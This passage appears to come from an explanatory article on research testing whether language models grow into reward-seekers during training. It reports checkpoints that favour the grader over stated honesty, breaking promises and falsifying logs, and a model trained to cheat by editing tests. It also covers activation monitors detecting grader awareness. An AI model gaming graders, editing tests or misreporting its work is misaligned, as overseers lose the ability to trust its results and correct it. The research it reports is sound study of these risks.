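| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The right-hand condition comes close to Turner's own definition of a reward optimizer. When the late checkpoint believed that the grader would prefer the task unfinished and the company's leadership would not, it left the task unfinished about nine times out of ten. The documents may also have made honesty more salient in general, since both copies of the early checkpoint broke the promise much less often than that checkpoint had before reading them. But that would affect both conditions, so it can't easily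 explain why the difference between them grew. A similar difference appeared in the test about falsifying logs.

The researchers repeated the experiment with harmless differences in coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. They trained 36 copies of each of four checkpoints, one for every combination of three style choices, six pairings of the grader, users, leadership and EU law, and two directions of preference. On average across 14 coding tests, copies of later checkpoints sided more strongly with the grader, though the trend was clear in some tests and weak or uncertain in others. Preferences changed comparatively little in pairings without the grader.

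Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models whose aims they knew. They trained three copies of an open-weight model, one each to please the grader, the user and the leadership. On short programming tasks the method identified the right party each time, but on three other tests it wrongly suggested that the user-pleasing model slightly favoured the grader. They also tested a version of the model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests. It shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. For a second model the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points, which matched Redwood's impression that this model had learned the cheating less thoroughly.

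Højmark and colleagues also collect evidence from newer models. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor that reads internal activations detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, unwritten reasoning about graders increased during training, and suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward. The representation therefore helped the model earn reward, as we would expect from Christiano's argument.

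The evidence that reward-seeking itself grows comes from a single training run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks, and doesn't show why the model follows the grader. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it values the grader's approval for itself or as a means to another end. In a discussion of the toy environment, one of the researchers involved wrote that they couldn't tell which applied to o3. The usual test is to offer the model a reward for revealing something a schemer would hide, but the late checkpoint reasoned at such length about the real purpose of any test that its choices fitted almost any interpretation. The researcher doubted that this model was coherently pursuing a hidden long-term aim, because it wasn't capable enough at long tasks.
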